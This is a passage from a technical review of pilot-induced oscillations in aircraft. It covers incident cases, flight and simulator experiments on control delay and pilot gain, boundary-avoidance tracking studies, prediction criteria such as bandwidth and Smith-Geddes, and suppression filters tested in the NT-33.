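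At 15,000 feet the Falcon's crew had enough altitude to let go of the controls, but the copilot told air traffic controllers, "We have problems with the controls." A pilot who believes that the aircraft has failed will try harder to control it, as Morgenfeld did. The Falcon came out of the oscillation after thrust and speed had dropped and the captain held a steady pull on the column. The F/A-22 recovered automatically. Once the angle to the airflow passed −36 degrees, its computers ignored the stick and held the tail fully in one direction, and the aircraft was back at 1 g about 8.5 seconds after the upset. Neither recovery involved letting go of the controls, but in both the alternating corrections stopped.

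Near the ground, a pilot seldom has time to stop an oscillation by releasing the controls. A C-17 military transport was approaching to land with one hydraulic system out when the pilot's crosswind correction set the wings rocking. He countered with the stick, and the ailerons reached their rate limit because the gain was too high both in the path from the stick and in the computers' feedback. The oscillation had a period of two seconds. At 15 feet, on a normal descent of roughly 12 feet per second, the wheels were just over a second from the runway. If the pilot had released the stick then, the aircraft would have touched down before finishing another cycle, at whatever bank angle it had reached.

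The copilot instead moved his stick against the pilot's for two cycles. If the control system adds the two commands together, opposing inputs partly cancel, which lowers the gain around the loop without either pilot letting go. This may have steadied the aircraft, but the recordings do not show whether the copilot's inputs or the go-around did more. The copilot's response could as easily have gone wrong, because two people half a second out of step would have added to each other's inputs for part of each cycle. The engineers later lowered the total gain, removed unneeded filters that had been adding lag, and shifted some of the ailerons' work to the spoilers.

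During refueling, the probe can hold an aircraft to the tanker after the pilot tries to back away. When the F-14 began to oscillate, its pilot immediately cut the power to idle and extended the speedbrakes, but the probe was still in the basket. Before the probe came free, the fighter was above the tanker's tail and banked 90 degrees, and an observing aircraft 500 feet to the side had to swerve to avoid it. Letting go of the controls also fails if the aircraft is out of trim (not balanced to fly hands-off), because the nose will move by itself. This is a particular risk after an autopilot disconnects.

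Training pilots to let go of the controls is still worthwhile, since letting go has no downside at altitude. But it helps little in the landings and refuellings where most of the severe cases occur.

### What case reports can show

All of these events are on record because something went badly wrong or came close to it. The committee collected its cases from public records and from conversations with manufacturers, airlines and investigators, and it notes that many of the older ones are poorly documented. It can say only that several undocumented PIOs reportedly occurred during the A320's development in the 1980s. Even the record of the Washington incident is incomplete, because an airliner's recorder samples the controls too infrequently to give more than approximate figures.

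Fly-by-wire and conventional aircraft are risky to compare because their events were not collected in the same way. The committee writes that almost every aircraft with full or partial fly-by-wire controls, from the F-16 to the B-2 bomber, had at least one APC event during its development. But the committee's list of fly-by-wire events includes incidents from the development of new airliners, which its list for conventional aircraft mostly leaves out. Test aircraft also carry instruments that record oscillations nobody would otherwise report. The committee concluded that fly-by-wire is not inherently more or less prone to severe events, and this evidence supports little more than that.

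The larger gap is that uneventful flights were not counted. About ten A320 incidents in gusty winds before 1995 show that the problem was real. Estimating how likely it was on a given landing would require knowing how many times A320s had landed in such winds with that flap setting, and the committee gives no such figure. The same applies to causes. Control surfaces ran at their rate limit in nearly all of these events, but nobody has counted how often they reach it on ordinary flights with no oscillation, so the cases cannot show how dangerous reaching the limit is.

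Trouble-free flights are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If all 34 of the 777's earlier landings were normal and every landing was equally risky, they rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a chance of oscillation above about 8 percent per landing. Enterprise's four good landings rule out only a chance above about one in two. Real landings differ in wind, pilot and aim, so the evidence is weaker still.

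A recording of one event can show the order in which things happened, how late each signal was, and whether the surfaces were at their limits. To learn what would have happened with a different pilot, a faster actuator or a gentler stick, someone has to fly the comparison. Among these cases, the 777 comes closest to that, because the engineers repeated one task with and without the integrator, and the oscillation went away without it.

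## Experiments on delay and on pilot behaviour

After the Enterprise landing, NASA engineers deliberately added delay to the controls of an F-8, a Navy fighter. They had replaced its mechanical controls with digital computers, so they could lengthen the delay in software. *In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll* (Berry, 1985) reports 170 evaluations by four test pilots on 16 flights. The pilots could add 20, 60, 100, 140 or 200 milliseconds, separately in pitch and roll. The F-8 already took about 130 milliseconds to move a control surface after the pilot moved the stick, so the total delay ranged from about 130 to 330 milliseconds.

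The engineers inserted the extra delay between the stick and the feedback that steadies the aircraft, so the feedback worked as before and only the pilot's commands arrived later. In Smith's calculation for Enterprise, the dead time also changed the aircraft's own response. The F-8 flights therefore come closer to testing the effect of late corrections alone.

### How much delay is too much?

The landings imitated the shuttle's. With the engine idling, the pilot descended at about ten degrees, began to flatten the descent 500 feet above the ground and touched down at around 190 knots. Berry compared the tasks by how quickly the Cooper-Harper rating worsened as the delay grew.

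| Task in calm air | What the pilot had to do | Sensitivity to delay in pitch | Sensitivity to delay in roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing | touch down anywhere on a 15,000-foot runway | lowest | lowest |
| Spot landing | touch down at the 5,000-foot marker | in between | about the same as a normal landing |
| Spot landing from an offset | the same, after moving from the runway's edge to its centreline from a height of 100 feet | highest | in between |
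| Formation flying | move quickly into position near another aircraft and hold it | in between | highest |

The marker made little difference in roll because it requires precision along the runway, not across it. During normal landings in rough air, delay in roll worsened the ratings more than it did in any calm-air task, while turbulence only slightly increased the effect of delay in pitch. The pilots said side gusts pushed the aircraft off the centreline, which gave them an extra steering task.

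Berry found that the ratings worsened steadily as delay increased, with no sudden collapse, and straight lines fitted most of them well. This roughly matches the crossover model. If the pilot contributes 0.2 seconds of delay, the highest stable crossover frequency is 4.8 radians per second with no added delay, 4.0 with 60 milliseconds, 3.3 with 140 and 3.0 with 200. Each increase in delay reduces the gain that the pilot can use, and whether the pilot needs the lost gain depends on the task.

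The two oscillations that Berry describes in detail fit this reading. In one, the added delay was only 60 milliseconds, but a crosswind gust near the ground "drove his gains up", the pilot said, and produced a "pretty good roll PIO". He rated the aircraft 6. The other occurred in formation flight with 140 milliseconds added, and the pilot could avoid it only by giving up the task. He rated the aircraft 7, the score at which a pilot can no longer perform adequately with tolerable effort. A fairly small delay combined with a gust thus caused similar difficulty to more than twice the added delay combined with a demanding position to hold.

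Berry acknowledges weaknesses in the flights. The pilots knew how much delay they had selected and mostly worked upwards from zero, so they may have expected each setting to be worse than the last. Berry answers that they were experienced test pilots, that none knew the others' ratings, and that repeated settings gave similar scores. Similar scores show that a pilot is consistent, but they don't rule out expectation when the pilot knows the setting. Still, expectation would hardly explain why the same delay worsened ratings more in one task than in another.

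The engineers did not measure stress. Berry calls tasks high-stress if their ratings worsened steeply with delay and low-stress if they worsened gradually, which assumes that stress makes pilots more sensitive to delay instead of testing it. The engineers could not measure turbulence either, and they had ratings in turbulence only for normal landings. The flights separate the effects of delay and task fairly well, but they do not show whether a task was sensitive to delay because it was difficult or because it was alarming. Berry also found that the military standard's limits on delay, if they assume high stress, looked reasonable for roll and possibly too strict for pitch.

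### The Orbiter with its rate limit removed

In flight, Enterprise had both a long delay and elevons that often ran at their rate limit. To study delay separately, Riley and Miller (1980), in *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays*, built a linear model of the Orbiter with almost no delay and perfect actuators, which have no rate limit. They then added delay in steps of about 31 milliseconds. Two astronauts, two research pilots and a simulation engineer flew the model in a moving simulator at NASA's Langley centre. One of the five had flown Enterprise.

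The subjects tracked a target aircraft instead of landing. For a minute at a time, they kept crosshairs on its tail pipe as it slowly changed height. The target's distance shrank from 600 feet to 300, so it grew in the sights. The experimenters hoped this would raise the subjects' gain, as an approaching runway would.

Oscillations appeared when the added delay was about as long as the one Enterprise had on its landing flights. They became more frequent with more delay and disappeared with less. This result is relevant to Smith's disagreement with Teper and colleagues over the pitch oscillation, because it shows that delay alone could make the Orbiter oscillate. The rate limit could still have made the oscillation worse in the real landing.

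The two delays match less closely than they seem to. The simulator itself took about 47 milliseconds to show the effect of a stick movement, so the subjects faced slightly more delay than the experimenters had added. The hand controller also differed from the shuttle's. The result is still useful because tracking a target revealed a tendency that had mostly not appeared in the simulated landings of 1978, much as the nose-angle exercise later did for the 777.

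### A helicopter that follows a vehicle

A helicopter's rotor typically takes about 70 milliseconds to respond and its actuators another 20 to 30, and any filtering or computing in a fly-by-wire system adds to that delay. The National Research Council committee describes a test, from a paper by Ockier, that added 100 milliseconds of delay to a research helicopter that already had 90.

The pilot hovered beside a board mounted on a vehicle. The vehicle then moved 100 metres sideways in 20 seconds, and the pilot had to stay with it, within three metres either way, and finish in a steady hover. Without the added delay, the flight was not entirely smooth but showed no tendency to PIO, and the rating was 5. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, a clear oscillation appeared and the rating rose to 7.

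Delay may not have been the main reason for the change in behaviour. The extra 100 milliseconds cut the helicopter's bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which a pilot can correct firmly and keep a safe margin, from 2.6 to 2.2 radians per second. This 15 percent loss seems small for such a change. Under the US Army's handling standard for helicopters, which takes account of bandwidth and delay, the slower version fell in the middle class, where a pilot can do the job with more work, but the rating of 7 belongs in the class below.

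The committee suspects coupling between the helicopter, the stick and the pilot's body. When the helicopter rolls, the cab jerks sideways and swings the pilot's arm, so the hand moves the stick and rolls the helicopter again. The pilot makes no decision in this second loop, and standard criteria leave it out. The added delay changes the timing of both this loop and the pilot's deliberate corrections, so the test could not separate their effects. Flying the same delay with a more heavily damped stick might have done so, and the committee mentions more damping as a possible remedy. The committee reports only one rating for each setting, so the two-point difference is only a rough indication of the size of the effect.

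### Measuring the pilot's own delay

So far, the calculations in this account have assumed a pilot delay of 0.2 seconds whatever the aircraft. Engineers can measure it by having a person balance an unstable process, much like a broom on a fingertip. Left alone, an error in such a process grows at a rate λ, so that it multiplies by about 2.7 every 1/λ seconds. A person who corrects in proportion to the error, with total delay T, can hold it only as long as

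λ · T < 1

If the experimenter raises λ until the person loses control, 1/λ at that moment gives an estimate of the total delay, T. Someone who fails at λ = 4 per second has a total delay of about a quarter of a second. Subtracting the equipment's delay leaves the person's delay. Riley and Miller used a mild version of this task as a distraction, requiring three of their subjects to hold a drifting tone steady with a thumb wheel while flying.

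*Measurements of Pilot Time Delay as Influenced by Controller Characteristics* (Privoznik, Berry and Bartoli, 1984) describes the use of a tester of this kind in a shuttle cockpit simulator. Four test pilots and one non-pilot made 450 runs with three sticks and two settings of system delay. The sticks were the shuttle's hand controller, which pivots at the palm, and light and heavy versions of a more conventional stick.

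Pilots had the shortest delays with the heavy stick. Their delays with the light stick and the shuttle's controller were longer and similar to each other, possibly because a heavier stick tenses the arm and a tense arm moves sooner. The heavier stick that NASA gave the Orbiter after the Enterprise landing may therefore also have made its pilots a little quicker.

With every stick, the pilots' own delay grew when the experimenters lengthened the system's, so the total loop delay rises by more than an engineer adds. This agrees with McRuer and Krendel's earlier finding that a pilot's latency depends on how much anticipation the aircraft requires, since pilots must anticipate a slower system more. Suppose that 100 extra milliseconds of delay in the aircraft added 20 milliseconds, an invented figure, to the pilot's delay. A loop delay of 0.30 seconds would then become 0.42 instead of 0.40, and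 the highest stable crossover frequency would fall to 3.7 radians per second instead of 3.9. An effect of that size would matter much less than the delay the engineer added.

### Avoiding a limit instead of following a target

All the models so far assume a pilot who tries to hold something at a desired value. William Gray, an instructor at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, doubted that this described the worst oscillations. One test pilot had told Gray about his own PIO, in which he alternated between trying not to hit the ground and trying not to lose control at low altitude, without aiming for anything in between. Morgenfeld seems to have been in a similar situation in the last seconds of his YF-22 flight, when he had given up the climb and was only trying to keep the nose off the runway.

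Gray (2005), in *Boundary-Avoidance Tracking*, turned this into a model. The pilot estimates the time left before reaching a limit, t, by dividing the distance to it by the closing speed. The pilot does nothing while t is longer than some value t₁, and makes the largest correction, K, when t has shrunk to t₂. In between, the correction grows in a straight line:

correction = K · (t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₂)

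Gray first based the model on distance alone, but it then reacted as strongly to a gentle descent ten feet above the ground as to a steep one, which no pilot would do. In his simulator runs that lasted longer than a minute, t₁ averaged 2.8 seconds and t₂ 0.3. With those values, a pilot 30 feet from a limit and closing at 10 feet per second does nothing. At 20 feet per second the pilot makes about half the largest correction, and at 40 about four-fifths. Small differences in speed produce large differences in gain, so the model's corrections can become violent with very little warning.

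Gray moved two opposing limits closer together around a simple oscillating system. The model first made one correction, then two, which a pilot would call a bobble. With the limits closer still, it oscillated steadily, and finally the swings grew until the corrections jumped from one extreme to the other, as the stick does in the worst recorded PIOs.

He then tested the idea on eight people, from fighter pilots with thousands of hours to someone who had flown only simulators. Each saw one line showing their height relative to another aircraft and two lines showing the limits. The limits moved 25 percent closer every minute, and the run ended when the subject crossed one. Everyone flew the ordinary aircraft first, then the same aircraft with 300 milliseconds of added delay, and then one with a rate limit on the tail.

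All the subjects immediately noticed that the delayed aircraft was harder to fly. Most found the rate limit less troublesome, and some thought nothing had changed until they reached the limit and lost control, which is a good laboratory example of a cliff. The comparison between the delay and the rate limit is weaker, because the rate-limited run always came last, when the subjects had had more practice.

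Gray adjusted K, t₁, t₂ and a reaction delay by hand until the model's corrections matched each subject's, usually in the oscillation that ended the run. He gives these values for four stretches of flight:

| Subject | Largest correction, as a share of that available | Reaction delay |
|---|---|---|
| Had flown only simulators, first oscillation | 100% | 0.30 s |
| Same person, another oscillation | 100% | 0.32 s |
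| Engineer with video-game experience | 65% | 0.15 s |
| Experienced fighter pilot | 38% | 0.17 s |

Across the 27 runs he analysed, subjects who were willing to move the stick further did not last as long. Gray connects this with what instructors teach about formation flying, which is to react early and keep the movements small. It is hard to tell whether large corrections caused the failures, though, because the fits come from the last seconds of each run, when a subject who was about to fail had every reason to move the stick as far as it would go.

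None of the subjects followed one part of the model, in which the pilot keeps full correction until the aircraft is back inside the limit. Once they had crossed the line, they eased off and prepared to stop on the other side. Gray points out that the run was over by then and nothing was at stake, so the model might still apply to a pilot who is about to hit the ground, a case his experiment could not test.

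### The same task with seven test pilots

Engineers at NASA's Ames centre used Gray's task to produce PIOs dependably so that they could test remedies. *Boundary Avoidance Tracking for Instigating Pilot Induced Oscillations*, by Craun, Acosta and colleagues, describes an experiment with seven test pilots in a simulator whose cab can move up and down by tens of feet. The pilots had to keep the aircraft's aiming mark inside a box on the display. The box rose and fell in a 30-second pattern, and its upper and lower edges moved 25 percent closer together each time the pattern repeated. A tone rose in pitch as the mark neared an edge.

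The experimenters also changed how fast the control surfaces could move. At 100 degrees per second, the pilots oscillated at least once in about 43 percent of 49 runs. At 40 degrees per second, they did so in about 92 percent of 72 runs. The aircraft, the pilots and the task were the same, so this is the clearest evidence among these experiments that a slower actuator makes PIOs more likely. However, the experimenters defined oscillation fairly generously. They counted one when a plot showed three or more large peaks and a visible lag, and did not require the half-cycle lag by which Klyde identifies a PIO.

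With the faster actuators, one pilot oscillated in every run, another in none, and the rest in 14 to 75 percent of runs. The percentages for the pilot with none suggest that he flew only six of these runs, so he might still have oscillated in up to about 40 percent of runs in a longer test. With the slower actuators, every pilot oscillated in at least 77 percent of runs.

Later papers disagree about how far PIO is due to the pilot or the aircraft. Brinkerink and Pavel, who examine Gray's idea for helicopters, call incorrect pilot behaviour a key contributor and think that prevention has concentrated on fixing the aircraft. *Pilot performance during simulated point and boundary avoidance tracking tasks* instead attributes PIO to the vehicle's proneness to bad interaction with its pilot. The Ames data help with this dispute, because they show that the pilot made a great difference in the better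 aircraft and much less in the worse one. A cautious pilot could avoid trouble at 100 degrees per second, but at 40 even the least affected pilots oscillated in most of their runs.

Part of the task's difficulty was artificial, since the largest group of failures came when the edges of the box jumped inwards and caught any pilot near them. The pilots disliked the task and found it exhausting. Avoiding oscillation was not enough to perform well, as some pilots who oscillated little still left the box early.

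### Brain signals as the limits close in

Saproo, Shih and colleagues (2016), in *Neural mechanisms underlying catastrophic failure in human-machine interaction during aerial navigation*, looked for signs of trouble in the person steering. Twelve people aged 19 to 33 steered a virtual aircraft up and down through a series of boxes, one every two seconds, for up to 90 seconds. The boxes shrank every 30 seconds, and missing one ended the run. The experimenters delayed the aircraft's response by 0.2 or 0.3 seconds, using two lags to make PIO-like behaviour more likely in people of differing skill. They mainly compared box sizes, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of delay itself.

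Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and a camera measured the pupils. Equipment faults and poor recordings left nine people in the analysis. As the boxes shrank, participants failed sooner, pushed the joystick harder and moved it more often, and the aircraft fell further out of step with their inputs. Their pupils also widened, a common sign of mental effort and arousal.

A classifier learned to tell from brain signals whether someone was flying through large boxes or smaller ones. Given one moment of each kind, it would tell which was which about 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. In roughly the ten seconds before the oscillation measure peaked, its output also differed between runs with strong oscillating stick movements and runs with weak ones. Saproo and colleagues see this difference as a possible early warning.

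That may be too hopeful. Most of the accuracy came from fast activity, between 32 and 55 cycles per second, which was strongest over areas that handle touch and body sensation. Muscles produce electrical signals in the same range. People moved the stick harder and more often as the boxes shrank, so the classifier may partly have been detecting hand movement. Slower activity at the front and centre of the scalp, which the authors consider less prone to such contamination, gave an accuracy of only 57 percent by itself.

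Saproo and colleagues suggest that high arousal makes people hold on to an outdated internal picture of how the aircraft responds. This resembles the post-transition retention that Klyde and colleagues describe in pilots whose aircraft has just changed. The evidence for Saproo and colleagues' suggestion comes largely from a study of rats playing against a computer, and the flying experiment did not test whether participants' internal pictures were outdated.

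The shrinking boxes also raised difficulty and arousal together, and always in the same order. A comparison of early and late flying through the large boxes suggested that simple fatigue explained little of the result. The signals could still have come from fear of missing, from concentration or from the extra movement.

### Does the pilot react later or correct harder?

In the crossover model, only the product w·T matters, so tripling a pilot's gain is as bad as tripling the loop delay. The loop in the earlier example had a delay of 0.3 seconds, 0.1 from the aircraft and 0.2 from the pilot. To match a threefold rise in gain, the pilot's delay would have to rise from 0.2 seconds to 0.8. Neither the balancing tests nor Gray's fits suggest that it rises that much. Gray's least experienced subject had nearly the same delay in both oscillations. The largest difference in the table above is about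 a factor of two, and it is between different people.

Gain can change that much within seconds. The F-14 pilot's stick movements tripled when he began to aim at the basket, and the F-8 pilot blamed a single gust for raising his gain. The largest correction also varied more between Gray's subjects than the reaction delay did, by a factor of 2.6. On this evidence, gain is probably what changes most in a pilot during a PIO.

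The evidence is still indirect because most of these experiments recorded only how far the stick moved. Gain is that movement divided by the error, so if the error triples, a pilot will move the stick three times as far with no change in gain. Saproo's subjects had to keep their errors smaller as the boxes shrank and still pushed harder, which suggests a real increase in gain, but the published comparisons do not include the ratio of movement to error. Gray fitted both gain and delay, by hand, for eight people. An experiment that could settle the question would vary delay and task separately, hide the settings from the pilots, shuffle their order, and track gain and delay in the same pilot.

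## Tests of prediction methods and remedies

Before a new aircraft flies, its designers can predict fairly well how it will respond to the stick, but they do not know how hard its pilots will correct. Prediction criteria avoid this uncertainty by assuming a pilot who always works to the same standard. Designers then need only compare the aircraft's frequency response with limits based on aircraft that pilots have already flown and rated.

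### Criteria for use before flight

The US military flying-qualities standard, MIL-STD-1797, sorts aircraft handling into three levels. Handling is satisfactory at Level 1. At Level 2 the pilot can do the job but has to work harder, and at Level 3 the pilot can control the aircraft but cannot do the job adequately. The standard also limits the aircraft's equivalent delay, which engineers find by fitting a simple model with a fixed time delay to the aircraft's response.

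| Level | Longest equivalent delay | Highest stable crossover frequency if the pilot adds 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 s | 5.2 rad/s |
| 2 | 0.20 s | 3.9 rad/s |
| 3 | 0.25 s | 3.5 rad/s |

The last column comes from the crossover model. Based on Teper and colleagues' estimate of 0.264 seconds, Enterprise would have failed to meet even the Level 3 limit, although its crews had given it excellent ratings on four landings.

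The bandwidth criterion, which the engineer Roger Hoh proposed, asks how fast a pilot can correct while keeping a safe margin. For pitch, a designer works it out as follows:

1. Find the frequency at which the nose angle lags the stick by 180 degrees. Call it ω₁₈₀.
2. Find the lower frequency at which the lag is only 135 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 45 degrees.
3. Find the frequency at which the aircraft's gain is twice its gain at ω₁₈₀, so that the pilot could double the corrections before reaching instability.
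4. Take the lower of the frequencies from steps 2 and 3. This is the bandwidth.

The designer also calculates a phase delay, which measures how quickly lag builds up beyond ω₁₈₀:

phase delay = (lag at 2ω₁₈₀ − 180°) / (57.3 · 2ω₁₈₀)

An aircraft with a long phase delay gives little warning, because a slightly faster correction brings much more lag.

The Smith-Geddes criterion estimates the frequency at which pilot and aircraft are likely to oscillate and checks the lag there. It grew out of the theory that Ralph Smith set out in *A Theory for Longitudinal Short-Period Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1977). The designer measures m, the average slope of the aircraft's gain between 1 and 6 radians per second, in decibels per doubling of frequency, and calculates

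criterion frequency = 6.0 + 0.24 · m

The criterion predicts a PIO if the nose angle lags the stick by 180 degrees or more at that frequency. A second check covers pilots who switch from tracking the nose angle to tracking the acceleration they feel. It adds the lag from a quarter-second pilot delay to the lag of that acceleration and applies the same 180-degree limit.

An idealised aircraft that behaves like an integrator with a delay can be used to compare the two criteria. Its gain halves with each doubling of frequency, so the slope m is −6 decibels per octave and the criterion frequency is about 4.6 radians per second.

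| Aircraft's delay | Bandwidth | Phase delay | Lag at the Smith-Geddes frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 7.9 rad/s | 0.05 s | 116° |
| 0.2 s | 3.9 rad/s | 0.10 s | 142° |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 rad/s | 0.15 s | 168° |
| 0.4 s | 2.0 rad/s | 0.20 s | 195° |

This aircraft reaches the Smith-Geddes limit at a delay of 0.34 seconds. Real aircraft have other lags, so they reach it at a shorter delay. Both criteria are linear, so they do not account for rate limits.

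### How the predictions compared with flight

In 1986 the military specification required that an aircraft not have a PIO but gave designers no way to predict one. In *Flight Test Evaluation of Techniques to Predict Longitudinal Pilot Induced Oscillations*, Bjorkman (1986) tested both methods on 18 combinations of aircraft and control system. She made her predictions before pilots landed each combination in the NT-33, a jet trainer whose computers can make it respond like other aircraft.

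Smith's theory correctly predicted which combinations would oscillate, and at what frequency, when the prediction did not depend on the choice of pilot model. Bjorkman also adapted both methods to predict a PIO rating, a score from 1 (no unwanted motion) to 6 (swings that grow even in normal flying). The adapted Smith method's predictions differed from the pilots' ratings by an average of 0.6 points, and the adapted bandwidth method's by 0.5.

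That is good agreement, but an error of half a point can matter. On this scale, a 3 means the pilot can prevent the motion by giving up some accuracy, and a 4 means sustained oscillations develop. Bjorkman had also prepared the methods using data from earlier landings in the NT-33, so her test was easier than predicting the behavior of an unfamiliar aircraft. She considered 18 combinations too few for definite conclusions.

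A broader count was much less favourable to Smith-Geddes. In the review that Klyde and colleagues cite, its pitch-attitude check flagged 48 of 51 configurations, but only 17 had oscillated, so at least 31 of the flags were false alarms. Even if the check caught all 17, it was right in only 20 cases. Predicting no oscillation for any configuration would have been right in 34 cases, but would have missed every dangerous one. The criterion is therefore useful mainly when it clears an aircraft, and it cleared only three of the 51 configurations.

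Manufacturers had similar doubts. According to "Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events", a chapter in a 1997 report by a National Research Council committee, Boeing found the attitude check probably too strict for roll control in large transports, and the makers of the F-16 and YF-22 raised comparable concerns. The committee recommended using all available criteria to warn of problems, but not to pass a design. It also found that in many past cases engineers had dismissed signs of trouble in analysis or simulation too early.

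Smith's approach did better on the T-45, a US Navy jet trainer that tended to swing from side to side while rolling out after landing. Engineers applied the pitch criterion to sideways motion and predicted that faster nosewheel steering would not remove the tendency to oscillate, and flights confirmed this. James Reinsberg of Boeing described the work at a 1999 NASA workshop, whose proceedings Shafer and Steinmetz (2001) compiled as *Pilot-Induced Oscillation Research*.

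To reduce the lag, the team then chose stronger yaw damping through the rudder. In flight the lag fell as predicted, but only for small pedal movements, because larger ones saturated the damper. Pilots' PIO ratings improved slightly, but the pilots disliked the way the aircraft leaned in turns and the feel of the brakes and pedals, none of which the criterion measured.

Hess's *Unified Theory for Aircraft Handling Qualities and Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* uses a detailed model of the pilot to predict a handling level, a PIO rating and a range of likely frequencies. He derived the method partly from flight results for 32 configurations, so its agreement with those results is not an independent test. The method covers one axis at a time and does not account for an overly sensitive stick, which contributed to the YF-22 accident.

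Linear criteria can also miss a PIO. On a large transport whose early software produced oscillations, the bandwidth and Smith-Geddes criteria both predicted none. Criteria that include the rate limit correctly predicted oscillations with the early software and none with the corrected version. One of them, the open-loop onset point, is based on the loop's gain and lag at the frequency where an actuator first reaches its rate limit. Two versions of one aircraft are a small sample, but the theory of rate limiting would predict that the linear criteria fail in this way.

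Pilots also disagree about the same aircraft, which limits how accurate any criterion can be. *PIO and Handling Qualities Prediction Using the USAFTPS Bjorkman PIO Data Set* (2024) uses data from the 1986 flights to try to explain some of this variation. It hypothesizes that the important factor is how long the oscillation after an abrupt movement stays large enough to interfere with the task. That time depends on the product of damping and frequency. For example, an oscillation at 5 radians per second with a damping ratio of 0.2 and one at 2.5 radians per second with a damping ratio of 0.4 both shrink to a tenth of their initial size in about 2.3 seconds. Two pilots might then rate an aircraft differently because one of them needs the nose to settle sooner.

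### Why simulators mislead

According to the National Research Council committee, a ground simulator may not reveal a PIO because the pilot does not feel the real accelerations, the view outside is imperfect, and it is hard to make the pilot feel urgency. The simulator also adds its own delay and may have a different stick from the aircraft's. The committee thought a good visual display usually matters more than a moving cab, because pilots with instrument training learn to trust their eyes over what they feel.

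The Orbiter tests suggest that urgency matters a great deal, because the simulators that understated the Orbiter's problem did have motion. With one set of control system configurations, average Cooper-Harper ratings from the ground simulator and the modified aircraft were within half a point of each other. Powers warns that this agreement may have been luck, because the pilots' comments differed. They complained about controlling the flight path in both, but about oscillation only in the air.

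Results for formation flying were more consistent. When pilots held a tight refuelling position behind another aircraft, they gave PIO ratings of around 3 in both the ground simulator and the modified aircraft. In the modified aircraft, their ratings for this task were also similar to those for landing. Powers concluded that tight formation flying in a moving ground simulator could give a reasonable first estimate of the risk of PIO in landing.

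For the landing itself, he considered in-flight simulation the only reliable method, and only with an artificial task that raised the pilot's workload to the level of real flights. Without the sideways correction and gust that the engineers had added, pilots who knew the simulated Orbiter could make an ordinary straight-in landing with little sign of oscillation. Realism also adds risk. In the modified aircraft, a button on the controls removed the simulated fault at once. In the single-seat F-8, the pilot could switch off the added delay, but the landing and its risks were real.

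Flight tests can also give misleading results if testers approach the danger in small steps, as the F-14's crew did behind the tanker. The committee therefore wanted at least one test pilot with a high-gain style and permission to explore freely. It admitted that programme managers seldom like such freedom.

The choice of pilots also matters, because test pilots adapt quickly and may compensate for a fault without noticing. Customers' pilots were the first to encounter several kinds of PIO on the 777, and Boeing's own pilots could usually reproduce them once they knew what to look for. Airbus tried to include pilots new to the aircraft, pilots who rarely encounter oscillations, and pilots with enough experience of them to explain what they felt.

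Saab developed a more mechanical test after the second Gripen crash. In the "klonk" method, the pilot moves the stick fully one way in pitch, then fully the other, reversing each time the nose reaches the peak of its response to the previous movement. The pilot adds roll at each reversal and then slowly reduces it. In a ten-klonk test, the stick hits the pitch stops ten times, and the tester checks whether the aircraft is still controllable. The committee reported that this revealed the kind of delay build-up that had destroyed the Gripen. Unlike a criterion based on a linear model of the pilot, the test needs no estimate of the pilot's gain, because the stick is always at its limit.

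Certification of airliners relies more on pilots' judgement than on prediction criteria. US rules set no numerical limit for PIO, but require that a pilot can control the aircraft without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The Federal Aviation Administration's flight test guide describes how to look for oscillations using tight capture and tracking tasks and a rating scale. These tests avoid the false alarms of a criterion such as Smith-Geddes, but they can miss a problem if the tasks do not raise the pilots' gain enough.

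### Less delay or less gain

Removing delay is the most direct remedy, and flights in the NT-33 in June 1981 show how much it can help. *An In-Flight Investigation of Pilot-Induced Oscillation Suppression Filters* (Bailey and Smith, 1981) reports 40 evaluations by three pilots, including co-author Rogers Smith. The pilots had to touch down within ten feet of the centreline in a zone 1,000 feet long, first after a straight approach and then after one that began over the runway's edge. They treated every landing as one they had to make. A safety pilot in the other seat independently rated what he saw.

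| Aircraft | Pilots' ratings | Safety pilot's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 90 milliseconds added | 5, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 140 milliseconds added | 9, 9 | 8, 8 |
| 180 milliseconds added | 10 | 9 |

These are Cooper-Harper ratings, so 140 milliseconds of delay turned a very good aircraft into one that pilots could barely control. Cutting that delay by 50 milliseconds would have improved the pilots' average rating by 3.5 points.

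Designers cannot always remove delay, because some of it comes from necessary filters. For example, a filter that keeps the pilot's commands from exciting vibrations in the structure also delays those commands. The committee expected this conflict to grow as lighter aircraft become more flexible and vibrate at lower frequencies, closer to those at which pilots make corrections.

Lowering the command gain is another possible remedy, but halving it in the NT-33 with 140 milliseconds of added delay left the aircraft's rating at 9. Only one pilot flew this version, but the result is plausible because a pilot can compensate for a constant loss of gain by moving the stick further. Lower gain helps more when the aircraft has become too sensitive for the pilot to adapt in time, as in the YF-22 and the A320.

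### Filters that detect an oscillation

The 1981 flights were meant mainly to test filters like the Orbiter's, which make the stick less sensitive when the pilot's movements become fast enough to suggest an oscillation. Three of the designs differed only in how steeply they cut the sensitivity.

| Aircraft | Filter | Pilots' ratings | Safety pilot's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 milliseconds added | weakest | 7, 8 | 7, 9 |
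| 140 milliseconds added | middle | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5, 8, 7, 8 |
| 140 milliseconds added | strongest | 4, 5 | 6, 7 |
| Sluggish | none | 7, 7, 8 | 8, 6, 7 |
| Sluggish | strongest | 8 | 6 |

With the strongest filter, the delayed aircraft's rating improved from 9 to an average of 4.5. The safety pilot's rating improved less, from 8 to 6.5. By his ratings, removing 50 milliseconds of delay helped slightly more than the best filter. Pilots flew eight other filter designs once each on the same aircraft and rated them from 7 to 10.

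The strongest filter succeeded, unexpectedly, while staying at its lowest sensitivity for almost the whole landing flare. It hardly adapted, so the pilot flew with a nearly constant, reduced stick sensitivity. Bailey and Smith had also tried halving the command gain to see whether a simple reduction would work as well, and it did not. The two reductions had different shapes, since the filter acted on a curved relation between stick and command, but the filter's better result remains unexplained.

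The middle filter kept changing the sensitivity during the flare, and the landings were erratic. One pilot flew it twice without knowing, and rated it 5 the first time and 9 the second. On the second occasion he made three landings, which the safety pilot scored 10, 6 and 8. So an adaptive filter can itself change the aircraft's response while the pilot is making a correction.

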